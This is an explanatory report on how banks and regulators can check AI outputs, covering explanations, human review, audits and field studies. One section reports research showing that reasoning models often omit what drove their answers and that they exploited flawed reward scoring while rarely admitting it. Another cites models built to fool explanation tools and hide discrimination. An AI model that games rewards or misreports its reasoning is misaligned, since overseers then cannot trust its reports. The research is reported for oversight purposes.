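Replay is more useful for finding out whether an error was a fluke. Suppose the bank still has the model and runs it on the designer's invoices 100 times. If $2,400 comes up three times, the designer was probably unlucky. If it comes up 97 times, the model consistently misreads this kind of invoice, and the bank should look for other freelancers with the same problem. Running the model in a repeatable mode would hide this difference, because it would give the same figure all 100 times in either case.

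### Why the scoring model gave its estimate

The scoring model is easier to replay, because the bank holds the file and the same inputs give the same estimate. Establishing how much each input contributed is harder. A common tool for this is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's gains fairly among its members. Here the members are facts about the applicant, and the gain is the difference between this applicant's estimated risk and the average.

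Suppose an applicant has a low income and past arrears, and the model estimates an 11% risk of default against an average of 4%.

| Facts supplied to the model | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4% |
| Low income only | 6% |
| Past arrears only | 5% |
| Both | 11% |

If income comes first, it adds 2 percentage points and arrears then add 5. If arrears come first, they add 1 point and income then adds 6. The Shapley value averages each fact's contribution over both orders, which gives 4 points to income and 3 to arrears and accounts for the whole gap of 7. With 20 facts there are more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values or uses a shortcut suited to the type of model.

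A model normally needs a value for every input, so the software must fill in any input it is supposed not to know, and the method leaves open how to do this. For example, a model might use only income and give a 6% risk to the poorer half of applicants and 2% to the richer half, where all the richer applicants own their homes and none of the poorer ones do. A poorer applicant's risk is then 2 points above the average. If the software fills in a missing income from all applicants, income gets both points and home ownership gets none. If it fills in the income from applicants with the same housing status, each gets 1 point. The lender could then tell a refused applicant that renting had counted against them, although the model never used housing status. Regulation B requires reasons that reflect what the lender actually considered or scored, so filling in values from all applicants suits a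 refusal notice better.

The main reason given for a refusal also depends on the comparison group. In the earlier points-based example, it was income because the lender compared the refused applicant with people who had just passed. If the lender used the average for all applicants instead, the main reason would be credit history, because the applicant scored 18 against an average of 24 for credit history and 25 against an average of 26 for income.

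*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared six explanation methods on several datasets, including one of German loan applicants. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had encountered such disagreements in their own work, and many settled them by personal preference or rule of thumb. The reasons a bank gives a refused applicant could therefore depend on which method its analyst prefers.

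Someone could also exploit these methods deliberately. Many explanation programs probe a model with artificial applicants. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated against real people but not against artificial ones. In many of their tests, two popular programs then attributed the models' decisions to a harmless feature. A validator examining a supplier's scoring model should keep this possibility in mind.

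The bank cannot tell from the disagreement which method is right, but it can check a stated reason directly. If the notice gives income as the main reason, an analyst can raise the income to the level of applicants who just passed and recalculate the score. If the score barely moves, the reason is doubtful. The bank could also use a simple additive score, where the formula shows each fact's contribution, but it would still have to choose a comparison group.

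Whatever method it uses, the bank should calculate and store the reasons when it makes the decision. In Han's credit experiment, a routine update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the approval threshold. The updated model could not reproduce or explain the original refusal.

None of this would have helped the designer much. The cap lowered the limit, so even a perfect explanation of the score would not have shown why the limit fell.

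### Whether written reasoning matches what drove the answer

A language model can give reasons for its answers in plain English, and *reasoning models* write out long working before they answer. This working is *faithful* if it reflects what actually led to the answer. To test this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question once on its own and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model answers C only when given the hint, the hint very probably caused the change, and faithful working would mention it.

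Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Claude's unfaithful working was longer on average than its faithful working, so a reviewer cannot rely on detail as a sign of candour. The researchers also trained models in settings where flawed scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but mentioned it less than 2% of the time in five of the six settings.

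Planted hints are artificial, and these rates describe only cases where a hint worked. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse, and counted the pairs where a model consistently gave the same answer to both and argued plausibly for each. This happened on 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks far better here than in Anthropic's test, but this method finds only reasoning that leads to a contradiction.

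Written reasoning is also more trustworthy when a task is too hard for the model to answer without it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2025 that when a hint was hard to decode, models almost always decoded it in their written reasoning. A credit memo is closer to the opposite case, because the model can produce an assessment of an applicant in a single step and then write a plausible justification.

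These rates all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so the bank should not assume that they apply to the model it buys today. It can run a version of the test itself, for example by taking 500 old applications, changing only the postcode or the applicant's name, and generating the memos again. Because of output drift, it should also regenerate the memos from the unaltered files to see how many change anyway. If 40 recommendations changed with the new postcodes, 10 changed without them, and no memo mentioned a postcode, the bank would have good evidence that postcodes influence the model and that the memos omit this.

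### Using one language model to check another

Checking every memo by hand is expensive, so a bank may want a second language model to do it. An early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023), found that GPT-4's choice between two answers matched people's choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 reached the same verdict in only 65% of pairs. Newer models may be more consistent, and the swap test is easy to repeat.

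Judging which answer reads better is also a different task from noticing two transposed digits. A checker helps most if it makes different mistakes from the model it checks. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies.

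Shared errors could make a checker much less useful to the bank. In the bank's test of invoices, the language model misread 32 of 400 applications. A checker that catches 80% of errors would leave about 6. If the checker makes the same mistake as the first model on 16 of the 32, it would catch none of those and 80% of the other 16, leaving about 19. The guard that compares the extracted income with the application form left 4 and needs no second model.

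Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* also supports the use of simple checks. It tested how agents handled simulated banking requests under different permission controls. Agents with only fixed structural checks completed more of the main tasks than agents under either of two systems that used a language model to grant or refuse permission. In separate tests, a model sometimes repeated a permission decision that contradicted the written rule, so asking it twice would not have exposed the mistake. The comparison of controls is only descriptive, because 47 of the 1,080 planned conversations had no known outcome. How agents recovered after a refusal also affected the results, and the higher completion rate does not show that fixed checks prevented more harmful tasks.

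Researchers measure laboratory catch rates using errors they already know about. In live work nobody has marked the wrong incomes, so a checker that raises few alarms may be working well or missing almost everything. The bank can find out by adding 20 test applications with deliberately altered incomes to the queue each week and counting how many the checker catches. It would need to remove the test applications before they reach an account. If it lets them go as far as the credit officers, it can measure the officers' catch rate too.

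## Experiments on people who sign off AI outputs

Case sign-off relies on the reviewer to catch the model's errors. The credit officer in the designer's case missed one, but had only the memo to work from. Researchers test how well professionals catch errors by giving them AI advice that is sometimes wrong and comparing their answers with the correct ones. Most of these experiments come from medicine, where researchers often know the right answer to each case.

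### How often professionals accept wrong advice

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review, describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. An officer makes the first kind by accepting an income of $2,400 when the invoices open on the screen contradict it, and the second by overlooking a forged payslip because the memo mentions no problem.

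*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

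Other experiments found smaller effects. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested people reading X-ray images. Correct AI feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or by 9.6 among students. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time with correct advice and 40.0% with incorrect advice. Their confidence did not vary with whether the advice was right, so a bank should not rely on officers to say when they need help.

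Training in AI does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had taken a course on using AI. Those given language-model advice with errors in three of six cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those given error-free advice.

Distrust does not always protect people from AI errors, either. The mostly nursing participants in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* trusted incorrect recommendations less on average, but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study of 223 dermatologists, who mostly kept to their own judgment instead of relying on AI. People can also rely on AI too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or a related bias in ten of them. It also found clinicians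 who dismissed alerts, or who lost trust after a few errors from a system that was performing as expected.

Many of these experiments include far more AI errors than a firm would tolerate. A trial of AI-assisted pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), is closer to ordinary use, with the AI's prediction wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations, and in 12 of these the pathologist adopted the AI's error in a way that met the trial's strict definition of harm. Those 12 are a tenth of the AI's wrong predictions, a much better record than the mammogram readers had.

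### When wrong advice looks well supported

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined whether citations help people check AI outputs. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw a language model's answers with passages from textbooks and guidelines. The physicians judged whether the passages supported the model's answers and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

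In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the passages supported the model kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues warn that these groups are small and that the study did not vary citation quality experimentally. The questions on which the model's error seemed well supported may also have been harder.

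The example bank's memo would expose the mistake if it showed the line reading $4,200 next to the extracted $2,400. A less detailed citation, such as "income verified from four invoices", sounds well supported but gives the officer nothing to compare.

### When the AI is better than the reviewer, and when it is worse

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone at MIT combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse.

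Most of those experiments predate today's language models, but later trials fit the second half of the pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several. In one by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who used AI for a first or second opinion did better than physicians with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. Chanda and colleagues also found that physicians were no more accurate than the AI they used.

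A likely explanation is that reviewers have to decide in each case whether to trust the AI's answer or their own judgement. Reviewers who are better than the AI at the task are usually better at recognising its mistakes, while those who are worse will override good answers about as readily as bad ones.

Firms should make the comparison for each type of case, because a model can read some documents better than the officer and others worse. The bank's language model read payslips correctly 99% of the time but misread 11 of 50 photographed invoices. A person who rereads every payslip may add as many mistakes as they remove, while a person who checks photographed invoices will probably improve on the model. The conditions in the December approval, which sent all photographed invoices to clerks, are consistent with this.

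### Discrimination in lending and hiring

Unlike a misread income, unequal treatment often leaves no evidence in the file. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether reviewers prevent it. They had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. One version of the AI was "generic" and discriminated, while another was designed to be fair.

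The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their review did not stop the discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but not bias by nationality. Participants' choices reflected their own preferences as much with the AI as without it. The experiment measured patterns across many choices and had no single right answer for each applicant, so it can't be used to calculate the share of AI errors that reviewers caught, for comparison with the medical studies.

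EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the results for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Changing the AI did more to reduce gender discrimination than asking people to supervise it. An officer who sees one application at a time could hardly notice that a model gives women lower limits, so looking for such patterns is a job for the model risk team.

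### Testing the remedies

**Deciding first.** Reviewers cannot simply adopt the AI's answer if they have to record their own before seeing it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested this in 2021, along with two other designs that slowed people down, on 199 volunteers who were changing meals to cut carbohydrates. The designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often when they committed to an answer first, whether the AI was right or wrong. Deciding first therefore seems to make people follow the AI less without making them better at judging when it is right. It would also use up most of the time the bank saves with a language model, so the bank might ask for it only on a random sample of files.

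**Showing uncertainty.** In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues at IBM asked volunteers to predict, with an AI's help, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. When the volunteers could see how confident the AI was, they trusted it more when its confidence was higher, but their decisions did not become more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge the AI lacks, which an officer with only the memo does not have.

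Explanations have a mixed record as well. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians advice from AI models, some of them deliberately biased. The biased advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation and by 9.1 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard a poor algorithm, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more as an output becomes harder to check. Putting the source document beside the figure makes checking easier, so it is a better use of the screen than a paragraph about the model's reasoning.

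The closest evidence on requiring written reasons comes from aviation. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that volunteers in a flight simulation made fewer automation-bias errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Writing a reason may have a similar effect, but if officers have to explain only their overrides, approval becomes the quickest way to finish a file. The bank could also require a short, specific reason for some approvals, such as which invoice lines add up to the income.

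**Smaller workloads.** In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers watch an automated system for failures in a simple flight simulator. When the automation was consistently reliable, volunteers who also had to steer and manage fuel detected about a third of the failures, while those who only had to watch detected nearly all of them. A credit officer is more like the first group. The experiment doesn't show how many files an officer can safely review per hour, but the bank could find out by varying the workload and measuring the catch rate.

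**Seeded errors.** People are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In a later experiment, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced the misses. Adding known errors to a reviewer's queue might similarly help the reviewer catch real ones. Airports use a similar method, inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags.

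Almost all of these tests lasted minutes or hours. An officer who has approved 50 correct files a day for two years may respond differently to any of the remedies.

### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer can correct the model's mistakes but can also introduce errors by changing correct outputs. Suppose the language model misreads the income in 2% of applications, and an officer who can see the documents corrects 85% of these errors but also replaces 1% of the correct figures with wrong ones.

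In 10,000 applications, the model misreads 200 incomes. The officer corrects 170 of these and misses 30, but also introduces errors into 98 of the 9,800 incomes that the model read correctly. That leaves 128 errors, or 1.28%. The officer has caught 85% of the model's errors but reduced the total by only 36%, and introduced most of the errors that remain.

If e is the model's error rate, c the share of errors the officer catches, and f the share of correct outputs the officer wrongly changes, then:

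error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

| Model's error rate | Errors missed | Correct figures spoiled | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.20% | 0.92% | 2.12% |
| 2% | 0.30% | 0.98% | 1.28% |
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.99% | 1.14% |
| 0.5% | 0.08% | 1.00% | 1.07% |

Review reduces errors only if e is greater than f ÷ (c + f), which is 1.16% here. If a model errs in 0.5% of cases, review by the same officer would more than double the error rate.

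The table holds the officer's catch rate constant as errors become rarer. If that rate fell from 85% to 70% when the model's error rate halved from 2% to 1%, the final error rate would be 1.29%, and the bank would have gained nothing from the better model.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally harmful. If the officer's errors are mostly about $50 and the model's understate people's incomes by half, review may be worthwhile even when it raises the count. The bank could repeat the calculation, counting applicants who end up with the wrong limit instead of errors.

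Checking the overrides is usually the improvement that takes the least work. The officer changes 268 figures in 10,000 applications, 170 rightly and 98 wrongly. If a second person rereads those 268 files, restores the original figure in 80 of the 98 and wrongly reverses 10 of the 170, the total falls to 58 errors, or 0.58%. These are 30 errors the officer missed, 18 wrong changes that remain and 10 right changes that were reversed. The second check takes about 45 hours at ten minutes a file.

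### How to measure a reviewer

The bank needs to estimate both c and f. It can estimate the catch rate, c, using the same altered test applications as for an AI checker. If the officer catches 34 of 40, the estimate is 85%, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 93% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). Over that interval, with the other assumptions unchanged, the final error rate could range from about 1.12% to 1.56%.

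A test with 40 seeded errors can identify an officer who approves everything, but it is too small to rank two competent officers. One who catches 34 errors and one who catches 30 may be equally good. The bank would need around 200 seeded errors to estimate the catch rate to within about 5 percentage points, and it could reach that number by pooling a whole team's results over several months.

The seeded errors have to resemble real ones. An income of $42,000,000 is too easy to spot, but $2,400 in place of $4,200 is a fair test. The bank can copy the kinds of mistake its model made in testing, in similar proportions. It should also keep seeded errors rare. If one file in ten contains a planted error, officers will probably be more alert than in normal work, and the measured detection rate will be too high.

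Seeded errors can't be used to estimate f, because every one of them needs correcting. Somebody has to reread the officer's overrides instead, as in the second check. If an officer wrongly changed 9 of 900 correct files, the estimate would be 1%, with an interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.9%.

Officers should know that the bank runs such tests, but not which files are tests. If managers use the results mainly to punish people, officers can protect themselves by overriding more often, which raises both c and f. Scoring officers on the final error rate would discourage this. The test files also need a mark in the audit trail, hidden from the officer, so that nobody later mistakes them for real customers' files.

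### The dispute over human review

In 2022, Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and made the best-known case against relying on reviewers. Green argued that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make matters worse because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a flawed system and to blame the reviewer when it fails. Green proposed requiring agencies to show first that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. Walter (2023), writing about the proposed AI Act, similarly concluded that nobody should rely on oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm.

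An experiment with a European savings bank gives some support to the worry about legitimacy. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, sent customers investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI with a human banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice, and customers were more likely to follow it. Further analysis suggested that having a person involved made the advice more appealing to customers, not that they thought it was better. Customers benefited from following the advice in this experiment, but the same effect would have cost them money if the advice had been bad.

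*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that officials at financial supervisors, including one at the Bank of England, thought keeping overall accountability mattered more than having people review individual outputs. At Bank of England roundtables in late 2025, participants said that agentic AI challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what systems can do (Bank of England, 2026). At the June meeting of the Bank's AI Consortium, members observed that firms rely widely on human review, although it is not practical everywhere (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). These are participants' opinions, and many of their firms would save money by reviewing less.

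In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) asked for people with the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and suggested that firms investigate staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. But if a model is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of its outputs, and only seeded errors can distinguish that reviewer from one who never looks. In the final version in October, the FSB also called for more intensive oversight in higher-risk uses and for clear triggers that make an agent seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees".

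Supporters of human judgment point to cases that no error rate covers. The German research institute HIIG argues from its study of credit lending that people are indispensable in ambiguous cases. A freelancer with one large client and a signed contract for next year may be a good risk for reasons the scoring model cannot represent. Reviewers' corrections can also alert the bank to a change before any loan defaults, for example if officers suddenly start correcting twice as many incomes.

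These arguments support giving people a role, but not necessarily that of approving every output. Green's criticism and the arithmetic apply mainly to case sign-off. A person who can stop the whole system does not need to be more accurate than the model on each application. They need to recognise when it is failing in general or doing something nobody approved, which the model's own reports may not show. They can also protect later customers, which an officer correcting a single file cannot do.

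The bank could therefore drop routine review of typed payslips if measurement showed that officers added more errors than they removed. It would move those officers to photographs, disputed figures and unusual incomes, and name a duty manager who can switch all applications to clerks without asking the cards business for permission. The bank needs to test how well the manager uses that power, just as it tests how well officers spot errors. In a drill, the model risk team could quietly raise the model's error rate on a set of test applications, then measure how long the manager takes to notice and how many more limits the system proposes before it stops.

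## Field studies of deployed models and audits, and surveys of firms

Some of the best evidence on deployed models comes from hospitals, where a patient's records usually show within days whether a prediction was right.

### A sepsis model in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic kept the details proprietary, so a hospital that did not test the model itself had to rely on Epic's claims about its accuracy.

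Epic reported accuracy as an *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model, using 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they tested, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%), yet it flagged 18% of all stays. It caught only 183 sepsis cases in which doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, and an alert could have made little difference in the other cases it caught. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before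 using it.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Some hospitals could therefore achieve Epic's figure, but a buyer could not know in advance whether theirs was one of them.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the poor results. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, but doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model was partly detecting their suspicions. A lender would make a similar mistake if its default model counted calls from its debt collectors as a warning sign. Epic had also checked the predictions against outcomes not based on clinical criteria, and the model did not transfer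 well between hospitals.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. This version uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had all adjusted it this way.

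| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

This time the measured figures were close to or better than Epic's own, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.86. At all four sites, the new version also beat the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

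The second row shows why a hospital still needs its own test. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. At 14, the model would have flagged about 800 patients correctly and about 5,300 wrongly.

The last row matters too. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases, which a risk officer could not learn from the AUC alone.

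The study measured how well the model predicted sepsis, not whether more patients survived. The alerts could also have influenced the outcome they were meant to predict, because the definition of sepsis depends partly on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates after the hospitals introduced the new version were similar to those in earlier years, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

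By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study and despite the published evidence against it.

### Lending models

Credit models are harder for outsiders to test because lenders keep both the models and the repayment data private. One way around this is to build realistic models, as Blattner and Spiess (2023) did with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* examined whether commercial tools can explain lending models reliably. According to FinRegLab, the team applied tools from seven technology companies and several open-source tools to the same models and compared the results.

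A short paper from the project, also titled *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, covers the results on discrimination. Some tools reliably identified the variables behind differences between groups, but removing those variables did not reliably produce a fairer model. This can happen when other variables carry much of the same information. Automated searches through many alternative models were more successful at improving measures of fairness.

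This suggests that a good tool could help the example bank's model risk team find a problem but not work out how to fix it. The bank would also need to test any tool on its own scoring model, because the study's models had never been used for real lending decisions.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited real decisions using proprietary data on about 80,000 personal loans from a major US fintech platform. Lenders keep race and gender out of their models to comply with fair lending law, but a model can still favour some groups without anyone intending it.

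An auditor with data on real loans can check for this by running outcomes analysis separately for each group. Suppose the card bank's model estimates a 3% default risk for a group of freelancers and for a group of salaried customers. If 2% of the freelancers and 4% of the salaried customers then default, the model is too harsh on freelancers and too lenient on salaried customers, even if employment type is not one of its inputs. Like other outcomes analysis, this check leaves out refused applicants.

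### New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

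The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, the *impact ratio* for women is 0.36 ÷ 0.50, or 0.72. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 warrants further examination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

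Those figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have used one that the law did not cover. Others may have commissioned an audit that was not finished, or posted one where the students did not find it. Others may have ignored the law, or completed an audit and decided that publishing it was too risky. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

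The main cause is the law's definition of a covered tool. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets the score overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview and work history 30% each therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same tool but gives the interview 40% and the score 30% does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision.

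Employers also have a financial reason to stay outside the law's scope. The penalty is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation. A published audit with a low ratio could expose the employer to a discrimination case that costs much more. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had more reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

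By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, including some from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. That is more public information about hiring tools than existed before the law, but it cannot show whether discrimination in hiring has fallen, because nobody knows how the audited tools compare with the rest.

### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review found enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

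Enforcement relied mainly on complaints, and the city received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT services firm. The low number is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. Those who tried to complain may not have got through, because the city's telephone line misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls, according to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*.

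The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. The Comptroller added that the department had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a statement reproduced by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

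### What an audit duty needs

New York's experience suggests that the scope of an audit duty should not depend on how the regulated firm describes its own decisions. A bank could apply this internally by auditing every system whose output reaches a credit decision, whatever weight the officer is supposed to give it. This would cover the language model from the start. A firm that can still claim an exception should have to record its reasons, as the EU AI Act requires of some providers, so that an inspector can examine them.

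Auditors also need access to hiring tools, but most employers lease them, so neither the employers nor their auditors can normally inspect the model or its training data. The city has no power over suppliers based elsewhere. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law and its rules largely let auditors decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may exclude some periods of past data if the report discloses this. Two auditors could therefore calculate different ratios for the same tool without breaking a rule. Accountants follow standards that call for suitable criteria before the work begins, partly to prevent such differences.

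Finally, someone other than the firm and its paid auditor has to check, and needs the skill to do it well. The department checked 32 companies and made a single finding, which would have looked like good news if the Comptroller had not repeated the work. A public register of all covered tools would also help, because an inspector could compare it with suppliers' customer lists. The city has no central register even of the audits, and each employer posts its own.

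### What British financial firms report

Surveys cover many more firms than field studies can. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full version, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The 2024 survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

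| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems rated high materiality | 16% | 7% |
| AI systems from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality systems from third parties | 35% | 53% |

The regulators caution against close comparison because the survey's respondents and scope changed. While the survey was open, Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) reported that the regulators were encouraging all firms to take part. Firms with more AI to report, or better records of it, may have been more willing to answer.

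In 2024, about 55% of uses of AI involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous, according to Financial Institutions News. These figures count each use once, however many decisions it involves, so a system that sets a million card limits a year has the same weight as one that helps choose a few office suppliers. In the 2026 survey, 80% of the firms that completed the full version had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for trades, payments or approving outcomes for customers.

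In 2024, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The 2026 results separate in-house and third-party systems. Some 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their in-house systems and 24% of third-party ones, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). For third-party systems, 81% relied on contracts and assurances from the vendor.

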